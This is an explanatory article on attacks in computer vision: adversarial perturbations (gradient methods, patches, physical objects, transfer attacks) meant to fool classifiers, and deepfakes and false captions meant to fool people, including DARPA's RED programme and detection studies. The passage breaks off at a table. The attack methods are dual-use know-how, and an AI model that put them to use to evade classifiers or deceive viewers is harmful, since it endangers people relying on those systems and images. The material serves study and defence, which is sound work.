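# Machine-Centric and Human-Centric Attacks in Computer Vision: Classifying Deceptive Images by Whom They Are Meant to Fool

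## What counts as an attack, and where the two families come from

In computer vision, a machine-centric attack is an input built to make a trained model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. A human-centric attack is an image or video built to make a viewer believe something false. Both terms belong to a small body of work that grew out of a programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. Most people in the field call the first kind adversarial examples and the second kind deepfakes or synthetic media.

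An attacker can add a faint pattern to a photograph of a yellow school bus so that an image-recognition program that labelled the original correctly now labels it "ostrich". The pattern is computed for this purpose and is too weak for the eye to notice, so a person still sees a school bus. This attack has to fool the program, and it can succeed even when everyone who looks at the picture identifies the bus correctly. Another attacker might use a computer-generated portrait of a woman who does not exist as a profile picture, to make a fake account look real. That attack has to fool the people who visit the account, and it can work without any program making a mistake.

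### The parts of an attack

The program that outputs "ostrich" is a classifier, a model that assigns an image a label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The program that produced the portrait is a generative model, which learns from a collection of images how to produce new ones that resemble them. One well-known type is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes images while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest during training, not to an attack. Diffusion models, a newer type, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. A detector is a model that labels an input either as authentic or as generated or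 altered.

The pattern on the bus is a perturbation, and the altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that a model errs on it. Yao (2025), in *Reverse Engineer of Deceptions*, a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, writes the relation as

x′ = x + δ,

where x is the original image, δ the perturbation and x′ the result. In the most common version the attacker keeps δ small by fixing a perturbation budget, ε, which the change to any one pixel may not exceed. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by eight steps at most. An algorithm A then looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget:

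δ = A(x, f, ε),

where f is the classifier under attack. An attacker who cannot inspect f can work from a substitute model, or can send f a series of inputs and study the answers.

This formula includes the victim, because the attacker computes the pattern against a particular classifier or a stand-in for it. The person who still sees a bus is represented only by ε, a rough estimate of how much change the eye will miss. A generative model makes a face from random numbers, and often a written description, and its computation does not involve the particular viewer who will later believe the face is real.

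An observer is a person or model that reads the image and gives an answer. The intended target is the observer whose error the attacker needs. Each case also needs a reference answer, which is the correct answer used to judge whether the observer is wrong. For the bus, the reference answer is "school bus" because that is what the photograph shows, and any person with normal sight can confirm it. For the portrait, the reference answer is a fact about the image's history. A deceived visitor correctly sees a woman's face but has a false belief about where the picture came from and whether the woman exists, and may have no way to look up that history.

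An attack requires someone who wants an error and has prepared an image to cause it. Classifiers mislabel many ordinary photographs, but these are not attacks because nobody prepared them to be mislabeled. A synthetic face that an illustrator captions as synthetic is not an attack either, because the illustrator is not trying to deceive anyone.

### Sorting by deceiver and deceived

Researchers classified attacks in the technical literature well before anyone called them machine-centric. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes a scheme by Barreno and colleagues with three dimensions. Two of them are how much control the attacker has over the model's training and whether the attacker wants a specific error or any error. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, classifies attacks by threat model, perturbation and benchmark. It divides the threat model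 into the type of false answer, the attacker's knowledge, the attack's specificity and its frequency (whether the attacker computes the image in one pass or refines it over many).

All of these headings assume that the victim is a model. The 2017 survey uses people only as the standard of comparison. It describes a false negative attack as one in which a person can recognise the image and the network cannot. A false positive can be an image that a person finds unrecognisable but that the network assigns to some class with high confidence. Neither description covers the profile picture.

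A workshop at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, included people among the possible victims. Its abstract, *Machine Deception*, is about the ability of learned systems to get people or other machines to accept something false or act on it. This covers more than attacks. The abstract counts Alan Turing's test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, as machine deception, and it mentions benign uses such as chatbots that imitate human agents to offer technical support or therapy. Bryce Goodman, one of the organisers, also had a more practical aim. He told Quartz that these systems show features of human intelligence but process information in a fundamentally different way, and said, "we're trying to show what hacks are possible and make it public".

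The workshop arranged its cases by who deceives and who is deceived. With two kinds of agent on each side, there are four possible pairs, and the abstract lists three. The last column of the table below classifies each pair only by who is deceived.

| Pair | Deceiver | Deceived | Examples | By the deceived alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-machine | Machine | Machine | Bot farms that manipulate ranking algorithms; evolutionary networks whose images fool deep neural networks | Machine-centric |
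| Human-machine | Person | Machine | Troll farms that manipulate ranking algorithms; a sticker on a stop sign against self-driving cars; printed eyeglasses against face recognition | Machine-centric |
| Machine-human | Machine | Person | GANs that produce realistic manipulations of audio and video | Human-centric |
| Human-human (not on the workshop's list) | Person | Person | A photograph that somebody retouches by hand to mislead viewers | Human-centric |

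The later scheme keeps the third column (the deceived party) and drops the second (the deceiver). It also covers only images and video, which excludes bot farms and troll farms. There is a good case for dropping the deceiver column, because the workshop's entries in it were debatable. The workshop listed the stop-sign sticker under human deceivers, but the person who puts up such a sticker may well have taken the design from an optimisation program. It listed the images from evolutionary networks under machine deceivers, but a person set those networks running. It also described the machine-human pair as involving a machine that is "leveraged" to deceive, which implies that someone is using the machine. Most of these cases have both a person and a program on the attacking side, so the choice of which to call the deceiver is largely a matter of emphasis, while the deceived party is usually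 easier to identify.

Still, classifying attacks only by their victim leaves out the attacker, and research on written deception suggests why that matters. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment (n = 501) in which people and a language model reworded statements to fool the same classifier, which judges whether a statement is truthful. People did better at making true statements look deceptive, while the language model was better and more efficient at making lies look true. The experiment's text analysis suggests that this was because people made targeted use of cues that signal deception, while the model applied generic changes that signal truth. The kind of attacker therefore changed which attacks succeeded against the same victim, a difference that a scheme recording only the victim would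 miss. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) proposes experiments on the pair that the workshop left out, in which people rewrite text to mislead other people, for comparison with machine-on-human and human-on-machine attacks. Both papers deal with text, and their results may not carry over to images, where a person can hardly compute a perturbation by hand.

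### DARPA puts both victims under one heading

DARPA began with attacks on machines. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) describes an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which aimed to create models that could defend themselves against a wide range of attacks. A year later, DARPA's solicitation notice for another programme, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), opens by noting that machine-learning techniques can be deceived both during training and in use. It adds that people are "similarly" open to deception by "adversarially falsified media", meaning images, video, audio and text.

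That "similarly" is the notice's only link between the two victims, and it is a loose one. The programme did not need a tighter link because it was concerned with the attacker. RED sought techniques to automatically identify the toolchain behind an attack, meaning the programs and steps used to make the deceptive item, and databases to record such toolchains. According to the notice, the tools and people behind an attack are often unclear, and recovering the tools may help identify the people. Looking for the toolchain makes equal sense for an altered photograph of a bus and a forged video.

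*Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (Route Fifty, 2020) relays an example from DARPA in which an intelligence analyst reviews a video that attackers have secretly altered, perhaps by changing a person's identity so that the analyst blames the wrong party. RED would isolate the altered data and check whether it has characteristics seen in other deepfake algorithms. A slightly modified public tool would suggest an adversary able to adapt existing software, while an input unlike anything on record might point to a highly skilled adversary with significant resources. In 2020 there was no settled vocabulary for distinguishing attacks on people from attacks on machines. The victim in this example is a person, but the article calls the forgery a "deepfake, or adversarial video" and elsewhere describes falsified media as producing adversarial machine learning attacks.

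The definition of an attack was just as loose. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, a deceptive information attack subtly alters information that a human or a machine-learning system uses, so as to change "a computational outcome in the adversary's favor". This fits a classifier better than an analyst, since few people would call an analyst's conclusions computational outcomes. But it makes the attacker's interest part of the definition, as does the programme's web page, DARPA's *RED*, which refers to falsified media "created with malicious intent". The benign chatbots of the 2017 workshop would therefore not count as attacks.

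RED began modestly. DARPA announced it on 1 July 2020 as an "Artificial Intelligence Exploration" opportunity and asked for eight-page proposals by the end of the month. The first phase was to produce algorithms that identify toolchains, and the second was to build the databases. Matt Turek managed the programme at first, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *RED* (2022) lists Bruce Draper as project lead by May 2022. Herd, in *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program*, reports that one award gave $971,000 over two years to a team from the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins University.

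DARPA had named two kinds of victim, but Herd's account of that project mentions only attacks on AI systems, and much of the research that uses RED's name also focuses on attacks against networks. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) defines RED as estimating the perturbation in an adversarial image and inferring what the attacker wanted. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) presents RED as a more holistic approach to making networks robust.

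### The two names and what they cover

The terms "machine-centric deception" and "human-centric deception" appear in the abstract of *Reverse Engineering of Deception (RED)*, a tutorial at the 2023 CVPR conference, one of the main meetings in computer vision. The abstract gives adversarial attacks on machine-learning models as its example of the first and GAN-created images that mislead human decision-making as its example of the second, but does not define either term further.

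A year later, the names appeared in the title of a hundred-page monograph, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (2024), by Yao, Guo and colleagues at Michigan State and Northeastern University. They ask almost the same question as the tutorial: given an attack of either kind, can one recover the adversary's knowledge and toolchain? Their introduction defines machine-centric attacks as "adversarial attacks designed to fool discriminative models", which are models that assign labels to inputs, as the bus classifier does, rather than generate new images. The closest they come to defining human-centric attacks is a phrase about human-centric deceptions, "particularly the utilization of generative models to fool human decision-making". The monograph therefore defines one family by its victim and describes the other mostly by its tool, which causes problems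 in harder cases.

The monograph devotes two of its four technical chapters to each family. The machine-centric chapters cover recovering the perturbation from an adversarial image and inferring facts about the victim model from attacks built against it. The first human-centric chapter covers model parsing, which estimates the design settings of a generative model from the images it produced. The second covers manipulation localization, which marks the altered region of a picture. Yao and colleagues present localization methods that handle conventional image editing as well as generative models. The human-centric family can therefore include a photograph that a person retouched by hand, which covers the pair that the 2017 workshop left out.

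In the monograph, "human-centric" means that an image is intended to fool people, whether or not anyone has tested that it does. The chapters on human-centric attacks study generators and altered regions, and none is about measuring what people believe.

The terms "machine-centric" and "human-centric" appear to be little used outside this tutorial and monograph. Yao's own 2025 thesis does not use either term in its introduction, which treats "deceptions" as threats against deep neural networks and mentions falsified media only as a parallel from DARPA's programme. Elsewhere, "human-centric" can mean something else. *Position* (2025), a paper on how human involvement changes attacks on AI-assisted decisions, counts "human-centric topics" in the adversarial AI literature from 2021 to 2025, and its categories include trust in AI systems, usability and human-in-the-loop work. An attack on a model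 can fall under that heading if a person relies on the model's advice. Anyone who searches the security literature for "human-centric" will have to check each time whether the word describes the victim of a deceptive image or a general interest in the people who use AI.

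## Attacks meant to fool a model

A machine-centric attack is the solution to an optimisation problem: find the change that does the most damage to the model's output while the image stays close to the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example", posed the problem the other way round. They asked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give the image x a chosen label l:

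minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel value of x + r still between 0 and 1. The double bars stand for the size of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so they searched for an approximate one. The "ostrich" label in the school-bus example comes from this paper, where AlexNet, an image-recognition network, gave that label to every altered photograph in one figure. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255.

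Later work usually starts from a fixed budget instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where θ stands for the network's internal numbers, y for the correct label and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. With the most common loss, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.05, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. A high loss is only a means to an end, because the attack succeeds when the label changes, and the loss can rise some way before that happens.

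These attacks do not require a deep network. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a gradient-based attack of this kind to test several widely used classifiers, including support vector machines, an older type of model.

### Measuring the size of a change

Defining the set S requires a measure of the size of δ, and two are standard. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a list of numbers.

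The two norms allow quite different changes to an image. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker may move all 3,072 values by eight steps, which gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74. Researchers also test CIFAR-10 models under an L2 budget of 0.5, including 20 of the models in *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. That budget allows less change overall, but the attacker can concentrate the change in one place. Moving a single value by half its range reaches the limit and leaves a speck. Moving every value by about 2.3 steps also reaches the limit, but the change is spread across the image and is very hard to see.

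Neither norm accounts for what the picture shows. A change has the same size whether it falls on a clear sky, where viewers might spot it, or on a lawn, where they probably wouldn't. Mądry and colleagues use the L-infinity norm but call fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

### Following the gradient

To find a damaging change within the budget, the attacker usually computes a gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Engineers already compute gradients to train a network, so the attacker can use the same software to compute them for the pixels instead of the network's internal numbers.

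Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each value. The attack moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, which takes only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this method caused one type of neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at a budget of 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

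The one-step method uses only the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may be different a short distance away. The iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a smaller step, recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. If a step changes any pixel value by more than the budget, the algorithm reduces the change to the limit. Mądry and colleagues compared the two methods on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

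More computation might find a more damaging change. To check, they took five images from each of two collections and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The test covered only ten images, and they acknowledged that isolated, much more damaging changes could still exist.

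### A linear case, worked through

It may seem odd that a change of 3% per pixel value could overturn a confident answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, where the arithmetic is simple. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by whether the total score is positive or negative. Write w for the list of weights. After the attack, the score changes from w·x to

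w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ,

so the attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as possible if the original score is positive. The best choice under an L-infinity budget is to lower every value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the contributions then push the score the same way, and it falls by

ε × m × n,

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.

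Take an image with 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255. The score moves by (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the classifier had labelled the photograph "school bus" with a score of 0.9, the score is now about −0.06 and the label flips, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. A budget of 7/255 would have moved the score by only 0.84 and left the label as it was. (The calculation assumes that every value has room to move. A pixel that is already fully black cannot get darker.)

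The attack depends almost entirely on the direction of the change. If every weight has the same size, 0.01, and a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel. The score then typically moves by about 0.017, roughly a fiftieth of what the attacker needs. The choice of norm also matters. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the best possible attack on this classifier moves the score by about 0.28, which is too little to change the same photograph's label.

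Experiments show the same gap between computed and random changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and computed changes with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues compared digits altered by computed changes with digits under random noise over fifteen times stronger. The noise left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with none of the digits altered by computed changes.

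The linear case proves that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument, that a network is linear in the region around a given image, and found it false. Many of the networks in use are made up of separate linear pieces, and the path from an original image to its altered version crossed many of them. Paths in the fast-gradient direction tended to cross more pieces than paths in random directions, the opposite of what the argument implies. The fast-gradient attack still works on deep networks because it only needs the gradient to point in a useful direction.

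### Which error, and what the attacker knows

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer and raises the loss for the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich", and lowers the loss for that label. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, calls the first kind error-generic evasion and the second error-specific evasion.

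Attacks on models that do more than pick a label can also be targeted or untargeted. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, gives the examples of a targeted attack that changes the boundary a model traces around an object and an untargeted attack that makes generated text incoherent. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so an attacker who alters the image can try to make the model produce a specific sentence.

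Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and internal numbers and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the model returns. Guo and colleagues place grey-box attacks in between, such as when the attacker knows the design but not the numbers. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) divides black-box attacks into those that use the scores the model attaches to its answers and those that use only the final answer. A transfer attack avoids most queries to the real model by relying on a substitute, in the hope that the real model makes the same mistake.

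How well this works depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues measured it on their resistant CIFAR-10 network, with seven steps of PGD and the same budget throughout:

| Model against which the attacker computes the change | Accuracy left on the resistant network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The same design with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| A separately trained copy of the resistant network | 64.2% |
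| The resistant network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |

An attacker would have gained almost nothing here from an ordinary substitute model, but a good copy of the target would have got them more than halfway to the white-box result.

Szegedy and colleagues had earlier measured transfer between small digit classifiers that had no such protection. The share of transferred images that fooled the second model ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. The highest figure was for two linear models that differed only in one training setting, and random noise of about the same size fooled the second model only 5.0% of the time. Images computed on the larger of two similar networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while images computed on the smaller one fooled the larger 6.6% of the time. These are old results on tiny models, and the size of the image changes varied between source models,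 so the exact numbers should not carry much weight today. They still show that keeping a model's internals secret does not reliably protect it, because an attacker may never need to see them.

### Where people remain in the definition

All of these attacks target a model, but most of their definitions also involve people, sometimes as the source of the correct label. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, y is the correct label, and in the usual test datasets it comes from a person's judgement of what a picture shows.

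The attacker also needs that judgement to hold after the change. Szegedy and colleagues assume it will, reasoning that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows, but a large enough budget allows perturbations that can. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which has no correct answer. So ε has to be small enough to keep the reference answer true, whether or not anyone notices the change.

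An attack meant to fool a model is usually also meant to escape people's notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake "despite resembling a valid input to a human". Guo and colleagues similarly expect the limit on the perturbation to keep people from becoming suspicious. Under both accounts, a change that would alarm any viewer falls outside the usual case, even if it fools the model.

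These two roles are easy to confuse because one number, ε, often serves both. The work of Goodfellow and colleagues shows the difference. They first argue for a small budget from the precision of image storage. An ordinary digital image stores only 256 levels per value, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to finer differences. But their budget of 0.25 for handwritten digits is about 64 levels, and a viewer could hardly miss it. They defend it by saying that people can still read the digits without difficulty. In that experiment, people guarantee the label, and it does not matter whether they notice the change. The common budget of 8/255 needs another justification. It spans eight storage levels, so the argument from storage precision does not apply, and only tests on viewers can establish whether the change goes unnoticed.

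Some attacks have no human bystander. Guo and colleagues mention industrial quality control, where an attack could let a defective product pass visual inspection. If software does the inspecting and nobody looks at the camera feed, the attacker can make the image as strange as they like. Guo and colleagues' general formula leaves out the human label and maximizes the difference between the model's output before the change and its output after. Taken literally, this means an attacker could succeed by moving a classifier from a wrong answer to the right one. The formula describes an attack only if the original answer was correct, so it still implicitly relies on the human label.

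### Faint patterns, patches and physical objects

The bystander matters most for faint perturbations, which people are not supposed to notice. Other machine-centric attacks give up on invisibility.

An adversarial patch is a small region that the attacker can fill with anything. Only its area is limited, so a per-pixel budget such as 8/255 does not apply. Viewers will see the patch, but they can also see that the object next to it has not changed, so the reference answer still holds.

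Physical attacks alter the scene in front of the camera. Guo and colleagues list printed patches, eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and textures applied to three-dimensional objects. The attacker does not control the pixels, which the camera produces and which vary with distance, angle, lighting and print quality. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values would fail as these conditions change, so the attacker looks for a design that raises the loss on average over many of them. The design generally has to be bolder than a faint perturbation.

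Wiyatno and colleagues concentrate on examples that are either imperceptible or "inconspicuously visible", because they think these have the clearest potential for malicious use. A passer-by can see every detail of a sticker on a stop sign and still take it for ordinary vandalism. The attacker only needs this person not to be suspicious, which is a weaker requirement than not seeing the sticker and depends much more on the setting. Colourful glasses may raise no suspicion in the street but attract attention at a border checkpoint.

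| Form of attack | What the attacker has to limit | What a bystander sees | Why the reference answer still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation | The change to each value, or the total change | Ideally nothing | The change is too small to alter the object |
| Visible patch | The area it covers | A patch, perhaps an odd one | The object is still recognisable |
| Physical object | What a printer or workshop can make and a camera can pick up | Glasses, a sticker, an unusual texture | The object is still what it was |
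| Unrecognisable pattern | Often nothing | Static or abstract shapes | There is no such object in the picture |

The last row contains the false positives of the 2017 survey of adversarial examples. They do not meet the definition of Wiyatno and colleagues because they do not resemble a valid input. They do meet the definition of machine-centric attacks in the monograph by Yao and colleagues, which requires only that an attack be designed to fool a discriminative model. The broader definition seems better for sorting attacks by target, because a bystander's suspicion matters to the attacker's plans but does not change which observer has to make the mistake.

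### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust accuracy, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A fixed test matters because developers who choose their own attacks may choose weak ones.

On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the top model on RobustBench, which was specially trained to resist attacks, correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones (its robust accuracy). A model with ordinary training, included on the leaderboard for comparison, correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and 0.0% of attacked ones.

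The results are much worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, for a model with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images.

Progress on CIFAR-10 was fast at first, then slowed. RobustBench lists a network from the 2018 paper by Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under attack. This is close to the 45.8% they had reported under PGD, their own strongest attack, which suggests that PGD is a good test. An entry from October 2020 reached 65.87%, a gain of about 22 points in under three years. The current leader, from 2024, is about eight points higher.

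The top result has not visibly changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 model first on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench*, from July, draws 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard for this budget, and none is newer than 2024. The problem may have become very hard to improve on, or researchers may have lost interest in small photographs or stopped submitting models. The leaderboard does not show which, so 73.71% is best read as the highest listed figure and not as a limit on what anyone could achieve.

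Even the listed figures are upper bounds, since an untried attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. RobustBench therefore has a second column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. The model in second place scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but another attack lowers its score to 73.10%. One model from 2021 dropped further, from 71.28% under AutoAttack alone to 64.20% when the evaluation added a transfer attack, which used altered images computed on the network the model was built from.

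All of these numbers are for faint perturbations of small photographs. A patch on a stop sign changes some pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a model's rank on this leaderboard doesn't show how well it would handle such a patch.

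## Attacks meant to fool a person

A human-centric attack depends on a false belief, but the belief varies from case to case. The viewer may believe that the picture is a photograph recorded by a camera (a belief about origin), that it shows a particular person or event (a belief about subject), or that the conclusion the attacker wants them to draw from it is true (a belief about the claim).

A synthetic portrait on a fake account works only if visitors hold three false beliefs: that the picture is a photograph, that the woman in it owns the account, and that a real person writes the posts. The attacker's goal is the third belief. The first two lead visitors to it, and an attacker who can produce it another way does not need them.

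A false caption can also fool a person. *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (2022), which describes a competition for software that detects misleading captions, gives the example of a 2014 photograph of President Obama and Anthony Fauci at a National Institutes of Health laboratory in Maryland, where they had come to learn about an Ebola vaccine. A false caption says the visit took place at a laboratory in Wuhan in 2015 and connects it with a "bat" project. Nobody generated or altered any part of the image, so a viewer who believes the caption is right that it is a photograph of Obama and Fauci, but wrong about the event and therefore about what the picture proves.

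| Case | Origin: did a camera record it? | Subject: does it show what the viewer thinks? | Claim: is the conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic portrait on a fake account | No | No, the woman does not exist | No |
| Face-swapped video of a politician | In part | No, the camera filmed someone else | Usually not |
| Genuine photograph with a false caption | Yes | The people, yes; the event, no | No |
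| Generated illustration beside a true news report | No | No | Yes |

The illustration in the last row is not an attack, even if a reader mistakes it for a photograph, because the editor only wanted to decorate a true report and did not need to fool anyone.

False captions are common. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of image-based misinformation that fact-checkers had examined, found that changes of context were more common than any other kind of manipulation at every point with enough data. Changes to the picture's content, by synthesis or editing, were the least common. This order matches the effort involved, since a change of context may need only a misleading caption. The survey did not measure how well each method deceives. Its data predate the image generators of 2025 and 2026, so the proportions may have changed.

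Yao and colleagues' description centres on generative models, so it would leave out the Maryland photograph. A definition based on the viewer's false belief fits it better, but still awkwardly, because nobody made the photograph to deceive and the attacker made only the caption.

People can also be misled into believing that a real photograph is AI-generated. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) mentions a politician who publicly and incorrectly claimed this about an authentic photograph of his opponent.

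### Methods of making synthetic media

In whole-image synthesis, a model produces every pixel. One example is StyleGAN2, a GAN from NVIDIA trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. It turns each new list of random numbers into a new face. StyleGAN2 lets a user control broad attributes such as pose separately from small random details such as freckles, as Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is this real?*, a study of how well people and software detect deepfakes.

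Diffusion tools such as Midjourney start from a written prompt, which another model can write. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave a real portrait to the image generators ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. They told each system to write a prompt that would recreate the portrait as accurately as possible, then had it make a new image from its own prompt.

Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body, usually in a video. A common method uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a face into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the face from that list. The classic version trains one encoder on both people's faces and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder learns to record what varies for both of them, such as pose, expression and lighting, while each decoder learns one person's features. The attacker encodes person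 A's face in each frame, rebuilds it with person B's decoder and pastes the result back into the frame. In the finished video, B appears to make A's expressions against the original background.

Local editing alters part of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. The user marks a region and often describes what should go there. A generative model then fills it with colours, edges and lighting that fit the surroundings. Long before such models, people did similar work by hand with programs such as Photoshop.

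An attacker cannot use gradient methods against a human viewer, because they cannot read the internal values of a brain as they can those of a classifier. Asking the viewer about changes to the image is a poor substitute. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so changing them one at a time and waiting three seconds for each answer would take about 27 days without a break. The answers would also be useless, because no viewer would notice a change to a single value. Training a GAN does involve a gradient, but it passes through the GAN's second network, not through a person.

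An attacker can generate as many candidate images as they like and keep the ones that look right. The attacker's own eye then serves the same role as the substitute network in a transfer attack. For an experiment in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt several times in Midjourney and kept the most realistic results. He argues that people who share such pictures online usually do the same. Kamali and colleagues generated over 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance.

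### Sensitivity and criterion

Most experiments on human-centric attacks test only beliefs about a picture's origin, by asking participants whether it is "real" or "AI". The share of correct answers is an incomplete summary, because it depends both on how well a participant can tell the two kinds of picture apart and on which answer the participant favours. For example, someone who always answers "AI" will label every generated image correctly, even if they cannot tell it from a real one.

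Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this kind, separates these two influences. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer an impression of artificiality, and that the strength of this impression follows one bell curve for AI images and another for photographs. The viewer answers "AI" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

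Two proportions are enough to calculate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI images that the observer calls AI. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of photographs that the observer calls AI. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. The observer leans towards "AI" if c is negative and towards "real" if it is positive.

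Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, calculated both measures for 19 vision-language models. Each model saw 132 AI portraits and 66 photographs, one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged all 132 AI portraits, along with 15 of the photographs (22.7%). A perfect hit rate breaks the formula, because z(1) is infinite. Kim and colleagues therefore add 0.5 to every count, which raises the two totals by one:

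H = 132.5 / 133 = 0.9962, so z(H) = 2.673

F = 15.5 / 67 = 0.2313, so z(F) = −0.734

d′ = 2.673 + 0.734 = 3.41

c = −½ (2.673 − 0.734) = −0.97

Without the correction, d′ was 5.50, which Kim and colleagues dismiss as an artefact. The corrected value of 3.41 still shows that the model separated these pictures very well, but it depends too much on the correction to be reliable to two decimal places.

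### People and models on the same portraits

The pictures came from the earlier experiment by Kim and Kim, who used 70 FFHQ photographs and two AI counterparts of each. Volunteers took the test online starting in August 2025. After four practice pictures with feedback, each person judged ten photographs and ten AI portraits with no time limit. Kim and colleagues used the public data to recalculate the results for 1,667 adults. Overall, people judged 85% of the pictures correctly, and accuracy fell steeply with age.

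| Age group | Participants | Correct answers | Average d′ |
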